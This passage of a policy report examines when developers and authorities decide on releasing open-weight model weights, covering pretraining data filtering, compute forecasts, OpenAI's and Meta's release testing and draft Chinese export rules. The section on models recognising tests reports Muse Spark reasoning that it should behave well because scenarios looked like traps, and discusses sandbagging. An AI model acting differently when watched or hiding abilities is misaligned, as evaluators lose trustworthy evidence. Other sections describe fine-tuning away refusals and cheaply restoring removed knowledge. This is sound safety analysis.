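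The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The control was a model of the same design trained on the unfiltered data. Filtering leaves less text, so the researchers trained the filtered models on a small part of their data twice to equalise the amount of training. For comparison, they also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a leading post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

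The researchers had to fix the exam, because a model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when shown only the answer choices. They also added a harder format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare them.

| Test | Unfiltered | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
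|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

In the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, but in the multiple-choice format they still did somewhat better than guessing. Filtering reduced general ability slightly, if at all. The stronger filter lowered the average score by about half a point, and the model with the weaker filter scored slightly above the control. O'Brien and colleagues caution that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

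They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. When the researchers instead trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the proxy exam didn't change. Businesses often adapt open-weight models to their own documents, and doing so could unintentionally remove a post-training safeguard.

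### What filtering did not prevent

Filtering limits what a model learns, but the model can still use information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence or combination of defences in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. This gap matters most for AI agents that can search the web. The researchers note that if a web search would find the dangerous information, a person could run the search without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

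Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not unwanted behaviour. Other teams had removed abusive or generally harmful text from training data, and some of their models became easier to prompt into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special knowledge. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make it harder to teach the model the correct facts later, but found no convincing improvement over filtering.

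The study covers one subject and one size of model. The models were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size, and the researchers didn't train them to hold conversations. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than these models. The attacks also set only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, because someone may find a better attack.

### Later results, for and against

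Several 2026 studies reproduced the main effect with other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and lost only a little in biology. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on data filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

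The choice of filter also affected how well the researchers could later train the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with word-level removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer would discover this kind of problem only after paying for pre-training.

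The most serious criticism of filtering is that its protection may not last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines filtering in models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The team, which like that of *Deep Ignorance* included the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. As in the language models, filtering reduced ability on the removed subject, left other abilities almost unchanged and had a larger effect in larger models. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

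Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 in computing time. They acknowledge that this assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to use it. That assumption is reasonable for protein models, because the sequences are mostly public. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, but they expected the data to be the harder part, since the WMDP datasets and exam had cost over $200,000 to make. For language models, filtering protects best where good training material on the subject is scarce, so restricting access to dangerous data would make the filter more useful.

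In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text and, as a second safeguard, interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Compared with a model that was only filtered, a model of about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. At 113 million parameters, it needed 3 times as much. General ability fell slightly.

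The absolute numbers are less reassuring, because the model with filtering alone caught up after about 100,000 tokens and the model with both protections after about 2 million, roughly 0.01 percent of the text used to pre-train it. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model predicts medical articles as well as the unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues measured exam answers. Glarou and Jaggi also removed a much broader subject from much smaller models. "Ten times more resistant" therefore describes particular models and tests, and an authority couldn't write it into a rule as a general property of filtering.

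Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and other work in which it failed on narrow scientific topics. They note that a developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run and have to retrain from scratch.

### Keeping both choices open

A developer that has filtered its training data can still either release the weights or keep them private. If it releases them, the public gets a model without the removed knowledge. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can add the knowledge back for customers who need it, such as vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford judge that a developer could do this reasonably efficiently, while an attacker would still need substantial resources. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest the simpler method of leaving the knowledge out and letting trusted users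 connect the model to a restricted library. This method relies on a filtered model's ability to use whatever text it receives, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get versions of a model with and without sensitive abilities from one training run. The researchers add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into its module. Deleting the module removes most of the ability. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with 800 million parameters. The results came close to those of separately trained filtered models, at about a fifth of the training cost. The method also worked much better than ordinary filtering when only part of the sensitive data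 was labelled. A developer could publish the weights without the modules and offer the complete model to approved users. However, the researchers used only about half a million tokens of further training when they tested whether the removed abilities could be restored, and they expect that an attacker with more data could restore some of the ability.

A developer that trains on unfiltered data has fewer options after evaluation. If tests show that its model has too much knowledge of dangerous biology, the developer can try unlearning, which attackers can undo, or pay for another training run on filtered data. The first run for each *Deep Ignorance* model took about five days on 128 processors, but training a leading model takes far longer and costs far more. An authority would then have to refuse publication when the pressure to allow it is strongest.

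An authority could therefore require preparation at training approval without deciding on release. It might ask any developer that wants to keep open release possible to filter agreed subjects out of its training data, or confine them to removable modules, and to document what it did. A developer that thinks this would spoil its product could instead commit to withholding the weights. In the terms of the earlier worked example, preparation lowers the probability that the finished model is dangerous, but tests are still needed to find out whether it worked.

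Requiring filtering would have drawbacks. Filtering removed harmless documents along with dangerous ones, and in the medical experiments the models lost some knowledge of biology. It also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. A model that can find a flaw to repair it can also find one to exploit it, and the US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 concerned this ability. For cyber risk, an authority would therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model or on a commitment to withhold the weights.

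Some protections can start after pre-training has begun. Glarou and Jaggi found that the removed subject was harder to restore when they started their suppression 20 or 60 percent of the way through pre-training. But in their larger models, starting at the beginning did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep and retained most of the resistance to restoration. Filtering leaves less room for a late start because it doesn't undo training on documents the model has already processed.

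### What compute predicts

If an authority knew at training approval what a model would be able to do, it could settle the release question then and lose little. The usual basis for such a forecast is the amount of computation in the run. A common rule of thumb, which O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier research, is

C = 6 × P × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An authority can calculate this from the training plan. For the *Deep Ignorance* models it gives about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the researchers measured 3.1 × 10²², mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. Two developers could thus train identical models and report amounts more than a third apart, so a compute threshold has to define which operations count.

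Compute predicts one thing well, which is how accurately a model predicts text. The measure of its errors is called loss. When researchers train models of increasing size with the same method on the same data, loss falls along a smooth curve. Roland and colleagues use such a curve to express how much a model has lost on a subject:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the unfiltered model)

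L gives the unfiltered model's loss after a given number of training steps, and L⁻¹ gives the number of steps at which the unfiltered model reached a given loss. A ratio of 0.1 means the tested model predicts text on the subject only as well as the unfiltered model did after a tenth of its training.

The filtering experiments also show a limit of capability forecasts. The filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models had the same design and amount of training, but the unfiltered models had the proxy biology knowledge and the filtered ones mostly lacked it. A rule based on compute would have treated them identically. A smooth fall in loss doesn't show when a model will become able to do a particular dangerous task, either. Casper and colleagues conclude that researchers still have no practical theory for predicting which abilities will emerge in leading models, and that unsafe ones might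 emerge even from filtered data.

Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French because a few French words appeared in some of them. Someone reading a description of the training data would not have predicted this. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering worked better on larger models, but they warn that very large models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, which could make filtering less effective again.

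Training compute is also a misleading measure of capability when developers change how they use it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI gaining more from additional post-training on a smaller model than from a larger pre-training run. A compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered only the weaker one.

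Small amounts of post-training can change test scores in ways that are hard to predict. As a check on their results, O'Brien and colleagues briefly trained their finished models on multiple-choice questions, using less than one ten-thousandth as many tokens as the original training. The unfiltered model's score on a test of predicting the last word of a passage rose by almost 10 points, while its general-knowledge score fell by 2. Some of these changes may come from familiarity with the format rather than new ability, but an authority would assess the model differently depending on whether it read the scores from before or after this training. At training approval, the developer may not yet have decided how much post-training to do.

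### What an applicant could prove on the day

For each subject in an application, the table separates what a developer could prove from what it could only estimate.

| Subject | What an applicant could prove | What it could only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The size of the planned pre-training run | How much post-training will follow and what it will add |
| Data | Which documents the filter removes, and its error rate on a labelled sample | Whether the remaining text teaches the same subject indirectly |
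| Protection | That the method works in small trial models | Whether it works at full size |
| Ability | What the developer's earlier models could do | Which dangerous tasks the new model will be able to do |
| Attacks | The cost of undoing the protection with known methods | The methods and data that attackers will have in later years |

A developer's best evidence would come from training small models with and without the filter, measuring the difference and projecting it to the planned size. The largest language models in the filtering studies described here have 6.9 billion parameters, so projecting to trillions would go far beyond the evidence. Training a full-size unfiltered control would settle the question, but the developer would have to pay for the run twice.

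An authority could reduce the uncertainty by attaching checks to the approval. In one of the larger protein models, the filter's effect on the removed subject was visible in intermediate copies and grew during training. A developer could therefore set limits in its application on the model's ability in the filtered subjects at, say, a quarter and half of the run, and stop if an intermediate copy exceeded them. The authority would then learn of a failed filter while the developer could still correct the data and start again, having spent only part of the cost of a full run.

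## OpenAI and Meta: release decided after testing

The nearest existing examples of a deferred decision come from OpenAI and Meta, which have each kept a finished model's weights private while testing the model, then published them. No authority required this, so the companies chose the tests, set the pass marks and announced the results themselves.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the weights of the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, 264 days later. It released smaller versions first, an approach called staged release. These had 124 million, 355 million (published in May) and 774 million parameters. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it had held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. *On the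 Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to get used to such models.

During the wait, OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, learned more about beneficial uses, and discussed norms for responsible publication with outside partners. It says this gave it the confidence to publish the two largest versions. The wait delayed publication but did not lead OpenAI to keep any version private.

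The evidence was also indirect because it came from people using the smaller versions of GPT-2. A lack of misuse with a weak model is only a rough guide to what people will do with a stronger one. Still, OpenAI could have stopped at the 774-million-parameter version if misuse had appeared.

Staged release works only if the weights stay private until their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, but research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

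### gpt-oss: the promise and the delays

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a new open-weight language model, the company's first since GPT-2. The French AI news site ActuIA reported that the model would have advanced reasoning abilities and come out within the year. Altman's promise resembled a commitment to publish, because he made it months before the final safety tests. But it set no exact date, and OpenAI risked only its reputation by breaking it.

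OpenAI postponed the launch twice. According to ActuIA, OpenAI attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time, not to safety concerns. In July, a week before the planned launch, Altman announced a second delay so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He didn't know how long that would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

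OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August 2025 (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). That was about three weeks after the launch date it had abandoned in July, far less than the eight months an authority could wait in the earlier worked example.

### The worst-case fine-tuning tests

Other developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can change. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore took the attacker's role. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of several million dollars or so, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

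The OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist tasks and giving it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that improves itself, but the researchers left it out because the model was far below the company's threshold and they didn't expect a little extra training to change that.

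The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could already get. Wallace and colleagues tested for this indirectly, by comparing the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. A result below o3 would suggest that gpt-oss was also below High, and a result close to the open-weight models would suggest that releasing it would add little risk.

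| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally ahead, clearly so on one test | Better at long written answers, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
| Biology, four tests with SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | No comparison |
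| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse on every test | No comparison | No measurement, but the researchers expected professionals to solve most tasks |

The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model failed every task unless it received hints. The researchers found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management and giving up too early, so more hacking practice didn't help much.

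The decision was closer in biology. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High capability in that field, so the High threshold was no longer far above what existing models could do. Wallace and colleagues said this made biology testing especially important. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available to the public, without substantially advancing the frontier.

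SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, took part in the outside tests, and Wallace and colleagues thank the evaluation organisation METR for feedback. OpenAI made the release decision. The researchers state that their results contributed to it and that they did not set out to make the final judgement on risk.

The tests assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, so the hundreds of versions without refusals that later appeared online did not contradict the results. The case for release was that such versions could add little risk.

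### Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta moved in the opposite direction, from open models to closed ones, and then partly back. It had become a leading advocate of open release through its Llama models, the last of which, from the Llama 4 family, it published in April 2025. It postponed Behemoth, the largest planned Llama 4 model, and has not published it. Press reports in May 2025 attributed the delay to disappointing improvements in the model's abilities, so Behemoth is not an example of safety tests stopping a release.

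In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). By then Meta had reorganised its AI work. *Life After Llama* reports that critics had accused the company of letting benchmark answers into Llama 4's training data, and that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale AI's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

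Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new group, on 8 April 2026 without public weights. It used the model in its assistant, Meta AI, and offered selected partners a private preview through an API. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open later versions.

Meta tested Muse Spark for three kinds of catastrophic risk: help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways people can no longer oversee or stop. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta rated the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. It could not rule out that public use would contribute materially to the disasters its framework describes. After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and approved the model for use in Meta AI.

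That approval depended heavily on Meta keeping control of the model. Meta had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and had also set up systems to detect persistent misuse and to monitor suspicious users over long periods. Meta could not have applied those two systems to copies of the model run by other people, so the April results supported a hosted service but did not show that publishing this version's weights would be safe.

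The same report also contains evidence on marginal risk. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on steps that tend to hold attackers back. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, 50 on biological threats and 92 on carrying out an operation, while the best of the open-weight models scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92. An already published model therefore did as well or better on the biological and operational tests. The "high risk" rating describes a model's absolute capabilities, so publishing Muse Spark might have added less danger than the rating suggests. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since small additions can accumulate.

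Muse Spark was weaker in cybersecurity. It solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, compared with 93 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower.

Meta (2026) reported on 9 July that a newer version, Muse Spark 1.1, also reached the high-risk level before safeguards. After adding several layers of protection, Meta again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

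### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters trained partly on the outputs of Muse Spark. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that Meta assessed the model for three risks before release and rated each moderate or lower. The model was too weak to count as frontier AI under Meta's framework. *Muse Glimmer* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives it 35 points on the firm's index of general ability, compared with 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2.

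Meta also promised that day to open the weights of its stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published alongside the announcement, Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power and that restricting superintelligence to a few institutions would itself be dangerous.

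Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after the promise, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is version 1.2, not the model Meta launched in April. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It also says that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework and that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The licence restricts some commercial uses.

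Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta launched Muse Wonder shortly before Muse Spark Open and has no plans to open it. According to the article, Wang cited security and performance as reasons why Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced models.

| Model | What the company had said about release | What it reported from testing | Weights on 15 October 2026 |
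|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | It would hold back the larger versions at first | Minimal evidence of misuse of earlier versions | Public in all four sizes |
| gpt-oss | It would publish an open model during 2025 | Below o3 on average after worst-case fine-tuning, with a small marginal risk | Public in both sizes |
| Muse Spark, April version | It hoped to open later versions | High risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, moderate or lower after them in Meta AI | Private |
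| Muse Glimmer | It announced the model on the day of release | Moderate or lower for all three risks | Public |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | It would open the weights within weeks | Release thresholds met after extra safety training | Public as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Wonder | It would keep the model closed | No claim that the weights would be safe to publish | Private |

Meta's reasons for passing Muse Spark 1.2 matter more than the pass itself. If Meta relied on the extra safety training, the decision depends on a kind of protection that OpenAI's researchers removed from their own model with modest effort. If it relied on comparable models already being public, its April comparison gives that argument some support. Meta might also have changed its criteria. It assessed the April version under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the October release under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework,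 so the two ratings may not be comparable. Outsiders need the full evaluation report to tell which explanation is right.

### Testers may not try hard enough

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't know how to bring the ability out, a process researchers call elicitation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their elicitation. They had little training data, with gaps in the skills it covered, and their cybersecurity set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other teams had improved results with more elaborate setups in which a model tracks its progress and delegates tasks. They also didn't train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data.

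OpenAI replies that it tried many approaches and most barely helped. In cybersecurity, teaching the model from successful examples and having it choose among several next steps added no more than four percentage points to its score. Repeated attempts would eventually raise the score, but the researchers estimate the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. They think a well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

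The comparison with other open-weight models is also cautious. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra biology training but didn't do the same for the other models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and probably overstated the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 lacks this margin of safety, because o3's below-High rating came from earlier tests that had their own limits.

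Weak elicitation matters more when a model is close to the threshold. In August 2025, gpt-oss did so poorly on the cybersecurity tests that a few missed points could not have changed the decision. In biology it matched o3 on the SecureBio tests, so a better attack could have mattered more. An authority that uses such tests could allow for this by setting the pass mark well below the level it considers dangerous, but it would then refuse some safe models.

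Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open describes strong safeguards in the published version but does not say whether Meta tried retraining the model for harmful tasks. On the day of release, PyTorch, a project that maintains widely used AI software, offered tools for adapting the model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. Wallace and colleagues used both methods in their tests. Meta may still report such a test, but anyone can now retrain the model for harmful tasks.

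### A model can become more dangerous after release

Even a thorough test measures only what a model can do at the time. Published weights don't change, but people can later give the model better tools, run several copies together or let it work longer on each problem.

After launching Muse Spark, Meta developed a mode called Muse Spark Contemplating, in which several agents work on a problem together and reason for longer. Meta considered the difference large enough to need a separate assessment, so it repeated the tests most relevant to stronger reasoning and found that the risk in Meta AI was still moderate or lower. A company that hosts its model can run such tests before switching on a new mode, but anyone with the weights of Muse Spark Open can build a similar mode without testing it.

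The cost of running a model can also fall quickly. Llama 3.1 405B needed specialised hardware that cost about $200,000. Muse Spark Open has twice as many parameters but uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion at a time. Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Unsloth, which converts models for use on ordinary machines, published its own version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, on release day.

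Testers can anticipate part of this by testing for the improvements they already know about. OpenAI gave the altered gpt-oss a browser and many attempts. To estimate what a rival model with scaffolding could do, it included in its evaluation Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

Another reply is that newer models overtake old ones, so an attacker in two years may have no reason to improve a model from today. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, Muse Glimmer scored 21 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released 16 months earlier. An attacker choosing between them in August 2026 would probably not have spent money on Llama 4. The marginal risk of a release can therefore shrink even while the model's abilities grow. This reply works for models that others soon surpass, but it assumes that somebody keeps publishing stronger ones, which increases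 the total risk. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level, and that developers would then need new methods to release them safely.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is less informative if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. The model might act more honestly than usual or hide an ability (sandbagging). Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, found in Muse Spark the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified scenarios as traps and reasoned that it should therefore behave well.

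Meta found that the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or launch decisions, and most used public material, which may have made them easier to recognise as tests. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never remarked that it was being evaluated. Meta also looked for sandbagging but found too little evidence to conclude that it was happening.

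This is a reasonable answer for the April launch. However, Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that observing its behaviour could not rule this out. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

Worst-case fine-tuning partly addresses the problem of models hiding abilities during tests. Testers train the model and reward it for succeeding, which should make an ability harder to hide. The method suits tests of whether a model could help a criminal, but it doesn't help much with loss of control, where testers want to know how an unaltered model will behave when nobody is checking. For that risk, it is better to use new, secret test scenarios and a period of hosted use in which the developer can monitor and correct the model.

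### Developers judging their own models

OpenAI and Meta both profit from releasing models, and both decide whether their own models are safe enough. Fortune reports that Meta admitted using special, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to obtain benchmark scores. Those scores were for marketing, not safety, but the case shows that a company can publish results that don't describe the model its users receive. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests have a milder version of this problem. The researchers disclosed that they tested a nearly final copy of the model, which they expected to have similar abilities to the released one.

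In the companies' defence, they have published findings that hurt them. Meta rated its own flagship model high risk before safeguards and included Apollo's result in the summary of its report. OpenAI embarrassed itself twice by missing a launch date, the second time to do more testing. Internal testers also have advantages over outsiders, including full access to the model, the best training software and enough computing power to imitate a well-funded attacker. An outside organisation with a small budget might elicit less of the model's capability and judge it less dangerous.

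Outside involvement is limited and not always independent. SecureBio and Apollo tested particular aspects of the models. In April, Meta also used PropensityBench, a safety test that the University of Maryland and Scale AI developed together, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI doesn't make the test a bad one, but it means Meta can't present the test as wholly external.

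According to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta's independent board would have authority over the safety criteria for releasing models. This separates the people who write the criteria from the people who build the product, but the board still answers for the same company and could write strict or lenient criteria. Zuckerberg also suggested that developers share intermediate copies of their models with the government during training, which would give a regulator its own evidence before any release decision.

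*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a more independent arrangement five years earlier, in which a neutral "staged release board" would decide which people and organisations get early access to a model. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board that controlled access would remove that fear. The board could not stop a model's release unless an authority gave it that power.

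None of these published models failed its final assessment, so the record can't show how strict the companies would be. OpenAI had also promised the weights of gpt-oss, and Meta those of Muse Spark 1.2, before announcing the results, so a failure would have meant publicly breaking a promise. Meta's handling of Muse Wonder shows that a developer may withhold a model, but Wang's reasons mix security with performance, and a company that sells hosted access also has a commercial motive to keep its best model closed.

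An authority could easily fix one weakness by requiring developers to publish the evidence before the weights. Meta dated its safety report on Muse Spark 20 days after the launch, but it could still have withdrawn the hosted model if outsiders had found a serious mistake in the report. With Muse Spark Open, it published the weights first and left the full evaluation report for later, when finding a mistake can no longer change the decision.

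## China: Kimi K3 and the draft export rules of October 2026

Chinese companies have also decided for themselves when to publish their models' weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. Under the proposal, a ministry would have a say after a model is trained and before its weights are published.

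### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Within a day of the launch, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (writing the parts of a website or app that users see). *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, calls this a first for a Chinese model. The article, dated 26 July, already describes K3 as an open-weight model, so observers expected the weights to be released before they were.

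Moonshot kept the weights private for eleven days while people tried the model. Without evidence that it could still have refused publication because of test results, this gap is better read as a schedule than as a deferred decision. The best evidence would be a test result from before 27 July, together with a standard that the model could have failed. The choice in July was Moonshot's, since the duty to register such weights with China's Commerce Ministry dates from October. The gap falls within the 10 to 14 days that RedMonk found typical of Chinese developers, and decisions that depended on test results would probably produce less regular delays.

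The length of the gap is weak evidence of how much testing Moonshot did, since a developer can finish its tests before the hosted launch. OpenAI's three extra weeks for gpt-oss were informative mainly because OpenAI also published what it had tested. The leaderboard result is no substitute for that information, because it measures how useful people find a model rather than how much the model could help an attacker.

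The hosted period still gave Moonshot until 27 July to withdraw K3 if users uncovered serious abuse. Even after publication, not everyone could run a model of that size immediately. Commey, who cites K3 as an example of a staged or compute-intensive release, counts access from when someone has both the weights and whatever else they need to use them.

### The ministry's talks with developers

The government was already considering limits before K3 came out. According to CNAS, Reuters reported on 8 July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, to discuss curbing overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a guide for Chinese manufacturers, describes the July talks as covering tiered export controls on the weights and core training data of frontier models.

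A ban on public release would have had the same effect as a commitment to withhold, but the state would have imposed it on every developer in the group. It would also have conflicted with official policy. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

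CNAS expects these two aims to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It adds that officials without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities may misjudge some models, and that an open model they wrongly clear would spread worldwide.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The government has revised the list regularly since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

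Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited entries cover:

- AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
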